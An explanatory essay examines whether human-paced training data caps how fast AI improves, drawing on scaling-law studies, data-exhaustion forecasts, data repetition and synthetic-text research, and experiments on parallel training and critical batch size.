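# Does human-paced training data limit how fast AI improves, and how much do parallel copies add?

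## The argument and what it assumes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from things that people have written, recorded or built, and people produce those things at a human pace. Some writers conclude that a single model cannot keep getting smarter faster than human intellect advances, because its training material arrives no faster than that. A developer can still run many copies of the model at once, so the amount of work AI does could grow enormously even if each copy is only a little smarter than its predecessors.

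Many forecasts include an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation of models speeds up the development of the next. If the argument is right, that process would stall, or at least slow to a pace people can keep up with.

### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short runs of characters that average about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters, or weights, are a very large set of numbers that determine how likely each possible next token is after any given stretch of text. Training adjusts these numbers. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a fixed body of data, and after each round the training program changes the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. As it learns to predict well, the model also picks up grammar,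 facts and a fair amount of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later in training. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a broken program. A test, a person or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts are new data that no human had to write, though people often still supply the tasks and the means of scoring.

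After training, a developer can run as many copies of the model as it can pay for. All copies start with the same weights, so a thousand of them are more like one worker in a thousand places than a thousand workers with different educations. Copies are good at parallel work, meaning jobs that can be done at the same time, but help much less with serial work, where each step needs the result of the one before. A thousand translators can finish a thousand letters in the time one translator needs for one, but a thousand chemists cannot speed up a reaction that takes a week. Extra machines do not shorten serial time, which is the time serial steps take.

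### The premises

Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A model's ability comes from its training data.
2. The data record human work, so new data appear at human speed, and data on long projects take long to make.
3. So the ability of one model cannot keep rising faster than human intellect does.
4. Copies can run side by side, so the total work done can still grow far faster.

The argument has no clear founding text, and most writers have put forward only part of it. The closest to a full statement is *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience. The author argues that extra computing power helps only if there is more data, that books and the internet already hold most of what humanity knows, and that getting new knowledge means testing ideas in the real world, which is slow. The author accepts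 that copies could speed things up by pooling what each one learns, but argues that every copy would still have to wait for its own actions and measurements. The author concludes that the upper limit for AI is probably the equivalent of a very intelligent human who somehow keeps all of human knowledge in their head.

*The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, a short post by James Betker (2023), makes the boldest version of the claim that ability comes from data. Betker, then at OpenAI, had trained many models and noticed that quite different designs behaved alike if they learned from the same data for long enough. He concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour and that everything else is a means of delivering computation. This is a practitioner's impression, and the post gives no measurements. It also covers only models with enough parameters and training time, so it leaves open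 how much data a better kind of learner would need.

That gap is a serious problem for the argument. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions. The two differ in sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If two learners can get such different results from the same amount of experience, the amount of data can't be the only thing that limits progress. One commenter on the takeoff essay made this objection, citing humans as proof that more efficient algorithms exist. The essay's author replied that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, which would make humans weaker evidence, but still called the part about algorithms the weakest in the essay.

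The claim about human speed has more recent support. *Experience Scaling* (2025) argues that a limited number of people can produce only a limited amount of new data, and that leading models already use data faster than people generate it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists a shortage of suitable pre-training data first among possible bottlenecks, but leaves open whether the shortage would hold up progress for years or only slow it. It also names simulation and RL as data sources that can grow with computing power instead of with the human population. The premise is therefore most plausible for pre-training and becomes less plausible as RL makes up more of training.

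The next step in the argument is that human data limits AI's ability. *Echo* (2026) describes training on static human data as having a ceiling, since it holds agents to the capabilities of the people who provided the demonstrations. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) sets the limit at current human science as a whole, which AI knowledge would not go beyond without learning directly from the real world. Both papers present the ceiling as a reason to train models on their own experience, and neither predicts that models will stop at it.

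A ceiling on a model's ability also differs from a limit on how fast it improves. A model that starts well below the best humans can improve as fast as its developers can manage, and the human pace of new data would slow it only once it had caught up. It also isn't obvious how high the ceiling is. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* points to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which did some of the same things its programmers tried to do, such as looking ahead through possible moves, but much faster and more accurately. A model might similarly learn general habits of reasoning from people and then apply them faster and more accurately than people do.

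Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a more careful version of the ceiling in a 2026 article on data bottlenecks. Its "human-quality ceiling" is roughly the best training data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things humans have built. Developers can improve their data up to that level by filtering out bad material or hiring better experts, but to go further they have to construct data better than anything that exists. According to the article, this will probably be harder but possible, partly because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

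### Stock, flow and delay

"Human timescale" can mean at least three things, and people switch between them. The first is the stock of existing records. The second is the flow of new records each year. The third is feedback delay, the calendar time between attempting a task and getting a score that training can use.

The stock took centuries to build up, but a model doesn't have to relive those centuries. Take a keen reader who gets through 250 words a minute, two hours a day, every day for 60 years:

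250 × 120 × 365 × 60 ≈ 657 million words ≈ 0.9 billion tokens

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters that anyone can download. Its pre-training covered 17 trillion tokens, or about 19,000 of these reading lifetimes. Training processes a large batch of text in parallel and then updates the parameters once. During Trinity Large's run, the developers raised the batch size to about 134 million tokens, which is nine years of the keen reader's reading. At that size, six or seven updates cover a lifetime of reading. Even if the run had lasted a full year, it would have covered more than fifty lifetimes a day.

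The comparison is rough. People also learn from sight, touch and conversation, and some of Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens were synthetic, meaning that software generated them. Forethought puts the gap between today's models and a person at five to six orders of magnitude, where the sum above gives a little over four. Either way, the time humanity took to write its records puts no practical limit on how fast a model can get through them. (How much the model learns per page is another matter, and there the human reader does far better.)

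Human pace could limit AI progress through the flow of new data, because models get through the existing stock so quickly. But people can also produce data in parallel. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras, which would yield about 300 years of experience in each job within four months. The scenario assumes a future learner about as sample-efficient as a person, so it isn't meant for today's models. Even for such a learner, the recordings wouldn't show any project longer than four months from start to finish. A complete new record of a five-year project takes five years, however many people are recording. The existing stock includes plenty of finished long projects, but often only the end product, such as a spreadsheet without the steps an expert took to build it.

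Concern about feedback delay predates language models. Kevin Kelly argued in *Thinkism*, an essay published on The Technium in about 2008, that thinking alone cannot cure cancer or explain ageing, because experiments on living things take days, months or years however intelligent the experimenter is. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) applied a similar point to training itself: practice on long tasks takes more real-world time, so developers can gather less data from it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reasoned in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* that if models must do days of work before anyone can tell whether they did it right, progress should have slowed as tasks got longer. It seemed to him to have stayed fast or even sped up, and he offered prize money for an explanation.

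### One model, many copies, and the pace of improvement

"Progress" also needs a careful definition. One model's ability is what it can do at all when given a task. Ngo proposed measuring this against people with a time limit. A "one-hour AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would beat most human experts on most cognitive tasks if the experts had an hour for each. He then extended the scale to groups, where a system might have to beat any *n* people working together for a time *t*. Beating one expert who has a year is a different achievement from beating a thousand experts who have an hour, and there is no reason to expect a model to reach both at the same time.

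*How much is 1.8 million years of work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses forecasts by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt for a 2030 model that works five times as fast as a human and runs in at least a million copies. Together, the copies could do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. At five times human speed, each copy does one year of work in that time, so the total requires 1.8 million copies. Steinhardt also expects such a model to do 2,500 years of learning in one day. Adding up the learning of a million copies that each study for a day at human speed gives a similar figure, about 2,700 years. Adding up the copies' time works for independent jobs. It is much less clear that it works for learning, because it assumes that one model can absorb what all the copies learned and that little of it overlaps.

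The rate at which the best models improve is a third quantity, and it need not rise in proportion to total work. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a human, which would provide 900 times the mental labour. The researchers did not expect 900 times the progress, because finding better algorithms often requires experiments that take a lot of computing power and time. Faster thinking also shortens serial work, which extra copies do not do. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that there may be a limit on how well research effort works in parallel, and that much depends on how quickly new technology raises that limit.

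The argument is most open to challenge on this third quantity. If copies doing AI research found a training method that gets more out of the same data, the growth in total work that the fourth premise allows would raise the ability of the next single model, and the third premise would fail. The argument holds only if the copies' work does little to improve models, or at least runs into limits of its own before it makes much difference.

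A limit can also slow improvement without stopping it from speeding up. Forethought illustrates this with made-up figures. Suppose AI would need four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A shortage of good data might stretch those steps to six months and a month and a half. Both would take longer, but the second would still be much shorter than the first.

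### Faster than which human progress?

The third premise compares a model with "human intellect", and whether it holds depends on what that phrase means. If it means one person's learning, models have already improved faster than any student could. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent and that by early 2023 they answered questions fluently, with more general knowledge than any living person. But the comparison is slightly unfair, because the model starts with the written record of everyone who came before it, which a student has to read a page at a time.

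A civilisation is harder to outpace than an individual. *Limits to Learning* explains that cultural evolution adds copying to individual learning, so a person's death no longer wipes out everything they had learned. To outpace a civilisation, AI would have to add to human knowledge faster than humanity does, and a high score on an exam about existing knowledge is little evidence that it can. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it will. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year and that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, with less of a speed-up where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Their estimate covers the combined labour of all AI systems, however, so it could be correct even if no single model gets far ahead of the best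 humans.

So no one kind of evidence can settle the whole argument. Scaling experiments, which track how a model's errors fall as developers add parameters, data and computation, test the premise that ability comes from data. Two kinds of evidence bear on the premise about human speed. Experiments on parallel training measure how much learning can happen side by side, and studies of slow feedback test whether a model must wait for long tasks to finish to become skilled at them. Cases where models outperform the people they learned from test the supposed limit on a single model's ability, and the record of frontier models tests whether that ability has risen faster than any comparable human rate. Experiments with many copies test how total work grows as copies multiply. The economics of research tests how much of that extra work would turn into better models, which the four premises leave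 out.

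## What scaling experiments say about the need for new data

Training a large model costs so much that a developer often gets only one attempt, so researchers try to predict the result from smaller models. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure each model's error, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The formula quantifies the argument's first premise because it shows how much a model improves with more data when nothing else changes.

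### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) published the best-known scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They wanted to know how a developer should split a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so doubling a model's size halves the number of tokens it can process with the same computation. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and recorded each model's loss.

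Loss is the usual measure of error in pre-training. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. At a loss of 2, the model gives the right token a probability of about 14% on average (strictly, a geometric average). The team fitted this formula to its results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β set how fast those two terms shrink as N and D grow, while A and B set their starting size.

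Hoffmann and colleagues' main practical finding was that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so a developer with four times the computation should double both. Under an earlier scaling law from OpenAI, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%, so the extra data more than made up for the smaller model.

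The fitted numbers turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, then refitted the same formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

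The original team confirmed that one cause was its fitting program stopping too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, inflating the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The original numbers implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the corrected formula implies about 20, the ratio the team had used for Chinchilla. Some uncertainty remains, particularly about B, whose standard error is 1,293.

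The advice to scale model size and data together has held up well, including when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reran the Chinchilla analysis with recalculated or deliberately altered parameter counts. The Chinchilla formula predicts loss less reliably for models much larger than those in the experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation widens. No model in the original experiments went through its text more than once, so the formula doesn't cover reusing data.

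### What slow data growth would cost

If the supply of data grows slowly, the last term of the formula shrinks slowly. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they revised in 2024, estimate that the stock of text on the indexed web grows by between 0 and 10% a year. Training sets for language models, by contrast, grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. So compare data that grow 5% a year with data that grow 2.5-fold. After one year, the data term is 1.05^−β or 2.5^−β times its former size:

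| | Data grow 5% a year | Data grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.28 (original fit) | term falls 1.4% | term falls 23% |
| β = 0.3658 (re-fit) | term falls 1.8% | term falls 28% |

The re-fitted exponent makes extra data more valuable, but the slow case still doesn't catch up, because data growing 5% a year take almost 19 years to increase 2.5-fold, whatever the exponent.

The data term is also a small part of the total loss. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the re-fitted formula gives a loss of about 1.97. No model can remove 1.82 of this, and finite model size and finite data add about 0.08 each. Increasing the data by 5% would lower the loss by about 0.001, and increasing it 2.5-fold would lower it by about 0.021.

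These sums support the argument only if data are the scarce input and if loss tracks ability.

Data weren't scarce while training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year. People's writing did not grow that fast, but developers used more of what people had already written, and they can keep doing so until the stock runs out. Even then, they can enlarge the model, which shrinks the A/N^α term until the loss levels off near E + B/D^β. The formula's constants also depend on the training method, so a better method could change any of them.

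A tiny fall in loss can go with a large but uneven gain in ability. By the re-fitted formula, Gopher's loss should be only about 0.026 (1.3%) higher than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large test collection, but it did worse in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Lowering Chinchilla's loss by another 0.026 through extra data alone would take more than 23 years if the data grew 5% a year, or about 15 months if it grew 2.5-fold a year. If developers had to wait for new human text and could change nothing else, the argument that human-paced data limits AI progress would be right about pre-training.

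### How much human text is left

The 2022 version of *Will we run out of data?* predicted that language models would use up high-quality text by 2024. In the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% chance of a date between 2026 and 2032. They did so partly because carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful than books and scientific papers, turned out to train models at least as well. The other reason was that developers could use the same text several times without much loss.

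The revised estimate starts from about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, though the true figure could be between 130 trillion and 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues judge that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed. Allowing for repeated use, they estimate that the usable text is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

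The date when the stock runs out also depends on how developers train their models. Many companies train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. In the revised forecast, a moderate version of this practice uses up the stock by 2027, and an extreme version does so by 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, which is comparable to the whole usable stock. Much of this text is on social media or in private messages, which developers can't use because of privacy law or because rivals own the data, and its quality is probably lower. Demand grows so quickly that using all of the private text as well as the public web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Hiring writers would not help much either. Ten million people typing for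 eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

By 2026, training sets had probably fallen behind their old growth trend of 2.4-fold a year. The largest sets in 2024 typically held around 10 trillion tokens, so that trend would have taken them to nearly 60 trillion by 2026. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives 20 trillion as the top of the typical range, and Trinity Large used 17 trillion. The leading companies often keep their figures secret, so the largest sets may be bigger. The same paper puts Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most training sets, at more than 100 trillion tokens, so developers have not run out of raw text, though they may be short of good text.

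Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) judges that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. It also claims that AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but that RL and other new techniques kept the overall pace up. It gives no measurements to support these judgments. If they are correct, the predicted data shortage has begun to affect developers, who have so far made up for it with other techniques.

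### Using the same text more than once

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the same text again. Each complete pass through a dataset is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure the effect of repetition, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

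To extend the Chinchilla formula to repeated data, the team replaced D with an "effective" amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U·R₀·(1 − e^(−R/R₀))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R₀ is a constant that the team estimated from its experiments at about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times as much as one, nearly as good as having four times the text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times as much. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes repeated use, so it would be wrong to multiply it by these figures.

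Extra computation can replace a surprising amount of training data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that, with only 100 million unique tokens, they could cut the loss by more than half by using larger models and making many more passes over the data, though this took about 7,000 times the computation of the usual single-pass recipe. They also found that adding code to the training mix could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks in ordinary language.

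The formula wrongly assumes that another pass over the same text never does harm, a flaw its creators knew about. A model that sees the same text too often starts to overfit, meaning that it memorises that text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for ways around this. They considered a developer with very little text and unlimited computation, a situation they expect because web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold. They trained their models on just 200 million tokens of web text and tried to get as much as possible out of it.

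With the usual settings, adding passes over the data or parameters eventually made the models worse. The team then strengthened weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by keeping parameters small. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models did consistently better, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43.

The next step was to train several models separately on the same text, each from a different random starting point, and average their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters did better together than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The likely reason is that each model picks up on different patterns in the text. (This gain depends on the models having different weights, so running more copies of one model would not produce it.)

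Combining all the techniques gave an estimated loss that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match. At 3% growth a year, the supply of human text would take about 55 years to grow that much. The result doesn't have to take much compute to run. When Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, it kept 83% of the group's advantage. The gains also appeared on three standard tests, where the best group beat the best ordinary model by 9% on average. In a separate experiment with mathematical text, groups trained on 4 billion tokens outperformed the usual method on 73 billion, which the team counts as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

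The experiments were tiny, however. Trinity Large trained on about 85,000 times as much text, and the 5.17-fold figure compares estimated limits with infinite computation. Fits at several dataset sizes suggest that the advantage would continue with more data, but extending this result to frontier models is still a forecast. The gain is also a one-off unless researchers keep finding similar improvements.

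Researchers are still looking for ways to use spare computation once natural text has run out. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies an extra stage of training before ordinary pre-training, and compares it with other methods both when text is scarce and when it is plentiful. It treats this stage and the techniques of Kim and colleagues as competing uses for the spare computation.

Models could certainly use data more efficiently. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) compares people with models using an estimate that the average college-aged person has encountered about 350 million words. Trinity Large was trained on about 36,000 times as much text. Even allowing for what people learn by other means, a fivefold gain in data efficiency would close only a small part of the gap.

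### Text written by models

Models can also write their own training text, much faster than people can. OpenAI's models reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion words a year, which Villalobos and colleagues say is close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. This volume alone doesn't show that synthetic text removes the need for new human text, because quantity isn't all that matters.

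A model's output is mostly a reworking of what the model has already learned. When researchers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models, the text tends to become more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues report that mixing in human text reduces this problem, and that synthetic data work best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. Checking adds new information by showing which of the model's attempts were right. Whether such data can be better than human work is separate from whether there can be enough of them.

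Some researchers have models turn existing human-written documents into additional training text, as in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026). The approach makes sense given how today's models learn. Forethought points out that a model masters an idea such as the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different settings, rather than from the original paper alone. For a new idea, a developer would have to generate that variety artificially, which Forethought thinks is possible but costly. It adds that with current methods, purely synthetic data often do worse than mixtures that include some human text.

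Because developers can also train on synthetic text, the supply of human writing doesn't set a fixed limit on the amount of training data. Human writing is still useful in training, though, and a developer with ten times as much synthetic text shouldn't expect it to help as much as ten times as much new human text would.

### The scaling paradox

*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), written by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, argues that the returns to data and computation look poor even without a shortage. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, the amount of data a model needs then rises as the 11th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the computation as the 20th. Halving the loss, which doubles the accuracy, would therefore take about 2,000 times the data, or a million times the computation.

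AI has progressed quickly even though its progress per unit of input has been unimpressive. Ord's explanation is that companies increased their inputs at an extraordinary rate. GPT-3 used about 70 times the computation of GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times that of GPT-3.

This is about the strongest evidence for the human-pace argument. If ability depends on multiplying the inputs, improvement will slow sharply when one of them can't be multiplied any more. A 2,000-fold increase in data takes less than nine years if data grows 2.4-fold a year, but more than 150 years if it grows 5% a year.

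However, Ord's measure of accuracy, the reciprocal of the loss, may exaggerate the problem. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss can never fall below E, the loss from what no model can predict. By Ord's measure, a model with Chinchilla's loss could become at most about 9% more accurate, even with infinite parameters and data. Models have improved far more than that since 2022 by any ordinary standard, so the measure must leave out most of what people mean by ability. Ord acknowledges that the practical effects of AI may grow much faster than its technical scores.

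*From AGI to ASI* leaves open how quickly AI's abilities will improve as effective computation grows. Effective computation counts both the machines and the efficiency of the training methods, so a method that needs half the computation counts as doubling the machines. If each further step in ability takes exponentially more effective computation, progress will be slow. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective computation, it will grow exponentially for as long as effective computation does. Scaling laws do not show which is right, because they predict loss and not the difficulty of the work a model can do.

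Better training methods offer another way out of the paradox. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI that each year computation grows fourfold and better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third, which together make effective computation grow twelvefold. He objects that better algorithms only reduce the computation needed at every level of accuracy, and that it still rises just as steeply from one level to the next. That is true at any one moment, but if the computation needed falls by a factor of three every year, the effect is the same as tripling the number of machines every year, and no human has to write anything extra. How much this helps depends on how long such improvements can continue and whether they save data as well as computation.

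### Better algorithms or better data

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range from 1.3-fold to 6.3-fold. *From AGI to ASI* cites about threefold a year from older studies and about sixfold from a newer one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after pre-training, such as better prompting and tool use, contribute a further factor of three each year.

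All of these figures measure computation. A method that reaches the same loss with a third of the computation might also need only a third of the data, or as much data as before. Villalobos and colleagues say they don't know how much of the gain comes from using data more efficiently, although they think data efficiency may be improving fast enough to make up for the shortage.

Forethought is more confident that the quantity of data won't limit progress. It defines software progress as getting the same abilities from less computation and less data. By that definition, AI systems that improve AI software would reduce the need for data, and they could use the same dataset in every experiment. But the article concedes that nobody is sure how much more sample-efficient language model training has become. The measured trend in computation therefore supports the claim about data only indirectly.

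Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by comparing older and newer models, but the newer ones often learned from better data. Better data lets a model reach a given score with less computation, so the improvement looks algorithmic. Forethought considers it quite plausible that a large fraction of the measured gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms, though it gives no figure.

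Research on data selection, by contrast, suggests that better data accounts for only a small part of progress. Villalobos and colleagues expect only modest gains from choosing training text more carefully. In one study they cite, removing weaker text helped less than tripling the size of the dataset. In another, better selection was worth about as much as 20% more data. But these results cover only the choice among existing texts. They do not measure the value of new examples from experts, which is where much of the recent spending has gone.

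Forethought suggests that if better data had been driving most of the progress, progress should have slowed in fields where training data are already close to the best that humans can produce. It finds it plausible that progress hasn't slowed there, which would mean that better data have contributed little, but it offers no measurements on this point either.

If much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from human experts supplying better training data, AI still depends on human work even when it needs fewer tokens, and further gains should become harder to find as the data approaches the best quality humans can produce. If the progress comes from better ways of learning, the slow supply of human text matters less each year.

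## Experiments on learning in parallel

Scaling laws leave out how long training takes. Developers can shorten training time by adding machines, and researchers have measured fairly well how far that works. It is less clear whether copies of a model can each learn something different and then combine what they learned. This matters more for the argument that human-paced data limits AI progress, because combining what the copies learned would make a single model more capable as well as increase the total work done.

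### How many machines train one model

Suppose a developer has 1,000 processors and trains a model on batches of 8 million tokens. Every processor starts with the same weights. (If the model is too big for one processor, a small group of them holds each copy.) One update then goes like this:

1. Each processor receives a different 8,000 tokens from the batch.
2. It predicts every token in its share and works out a gradient, which is a list of how to change each parameter to lower the loss on that text.
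3. The processors exchange their gradients and take the average.
4. Each processor uses the average to make the same change to its weights, so all 1,000 copies are identical again.

In data parallelism, extra processors let each update cover more text. The updates still happen one after another, because each gradient depends on the weights from the previous update.

The gradient from a few pages of text partly reflects the quirks of those pages. Averaging over more text cancels out the quirks, much as a larger sample makes an opinion poll more accurate. A more accurate gradient lets the developer make a bigger change at each update. Past a certain point, though, adding text to the batch hardly changes the average, so most of the extra text is wasted.

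Below that point, adding machines can speed up training almost proportionally. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Goyal and colleagues cut the training time of an image classifier from 29 hours to one without losing accuracy. They used 256 processors instead of 8 and a batch 32 times as large.

### The trade-off between time and data

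McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with a formula that researchers still use:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates a model needs to reach a given loss, and E is the number of examples (tokens, for a language model) it processes along the way. Smin is the fewest updates it could need, however large the batch, and Emin is the fewest examples it could need, however slow the training. The critical batch size is Emin divided by Smin, and training at that size takes twice Smin updates and twice Emin examples.

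Since E is the batch size B multiplied by S, the formula rearranges to:

S = Smin + Emin/B

E = Emin + Smin × B

A larger batch shrinks only the second part of S, while E keeps growing for as long as B does.

If a model needs at least 10^12 tokens (a trillion) and has a critical batch size of 10^7 tokens (10 million), its Smin is 10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 updates.

| Tokens per batch | Updates needed | Tokens used |
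|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,100,000 | 1.1 trillion |
| 10 million (critical) | 200,000 | 2 trillion |
| 100 million | 110,000 | 11 trillion |
| 1 billion | 101,000 | 101 trillion |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to ten times that cuts the number of updates from 200,000 to 110,000 but raises the tokens used from 2 trillion to 11 trillion. Another tenfold increase cuts the updates by only a further 8% and uses 101 trillion tokens, which is about a third of all usable public text, by Villalobos and colleagues' estimate.

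Parallel training uses more data to finish sooner. This tradeoff is good below the critical batch size, where going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per batch removes more than four-fifths of the updates while using less than twice as many tokens in total. Above that size, the tradeoff is very poor, especially for a developer who is already short of text.

The same arithmetic applies to forecasts that add up the learning of many copies, such as Jacob Steinhardt's forecast of 2,500 years of learning in a day. If each copy supplies part of a batch, adding copies speeds up learning proportionally only while the batch is well below its critical size. At ten times the critical size, each token contributes one-eleventh of what it would in the run that uses the fewest tokens.

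McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a way to predict the critical batch size from gradient noise, which is how much the gradients differ between examples. The prediction was right to within about a factor of ten on eight tasks. Useful batch sizes ranged from tens of thousands of images for image recognition to millions of moments of play for the video game Dota 2. They expected harder tasks to have noisier gradients and so to benefit from more parallel work. If that holds generally, the difficulty of advanced tasks is a reason to expect parallel experience to help.

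The 2018 formula implies that a batch of a single example wastes the least data, but Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that experiments with current training methods contradict this. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained a 610-million-parameter model on the same amount of text at many batch sizes, adjusting the other settings for each. The loss was lowest (2.563) with 252 stretches of text per batch, slightly higher with 63 (2.579) and much higher with 8,064 (2.891). The formula fits well except at the smallest batches.

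### How the critical batch size grows

Since 2025, several teams have found that the critical batch size depends mainly on how much data the model trains on. Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras found that it grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found almost the same exponent, 0.47, using a different training method. *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods* (2026) describes the dependence on model size as weak.

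Because the critical batch grows with the square root of the amount of text, 100 times as much text makes it only about ten times as large, and a run at the critical batch then needs about ten times as many updates. More machines can share much of the extra work, but the number of updates that must run one after another still grows. If the supply of text grows by only 5% a year, the critical batch grows by about 2.5% a year, regardless of the supply of processors. A shortage of human data therefore also limits how many machines can usefully train one model in this way.

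Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at different points during training. They trained saved versions of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They looked for the largest batch size that raised the loss by no more than 0.01. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens, with a similar pattern for both models.

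This suggested starting with small batches and enlarging them during training. Merrill and colleagues used this schedule to train a 1-billion-parameter model with 43% fewer updates than the original run and reached a slightly better final loss. They also found that the gradient noise measure proposed in 2018 underestimates the critical batch size of language models by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the measure as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate.

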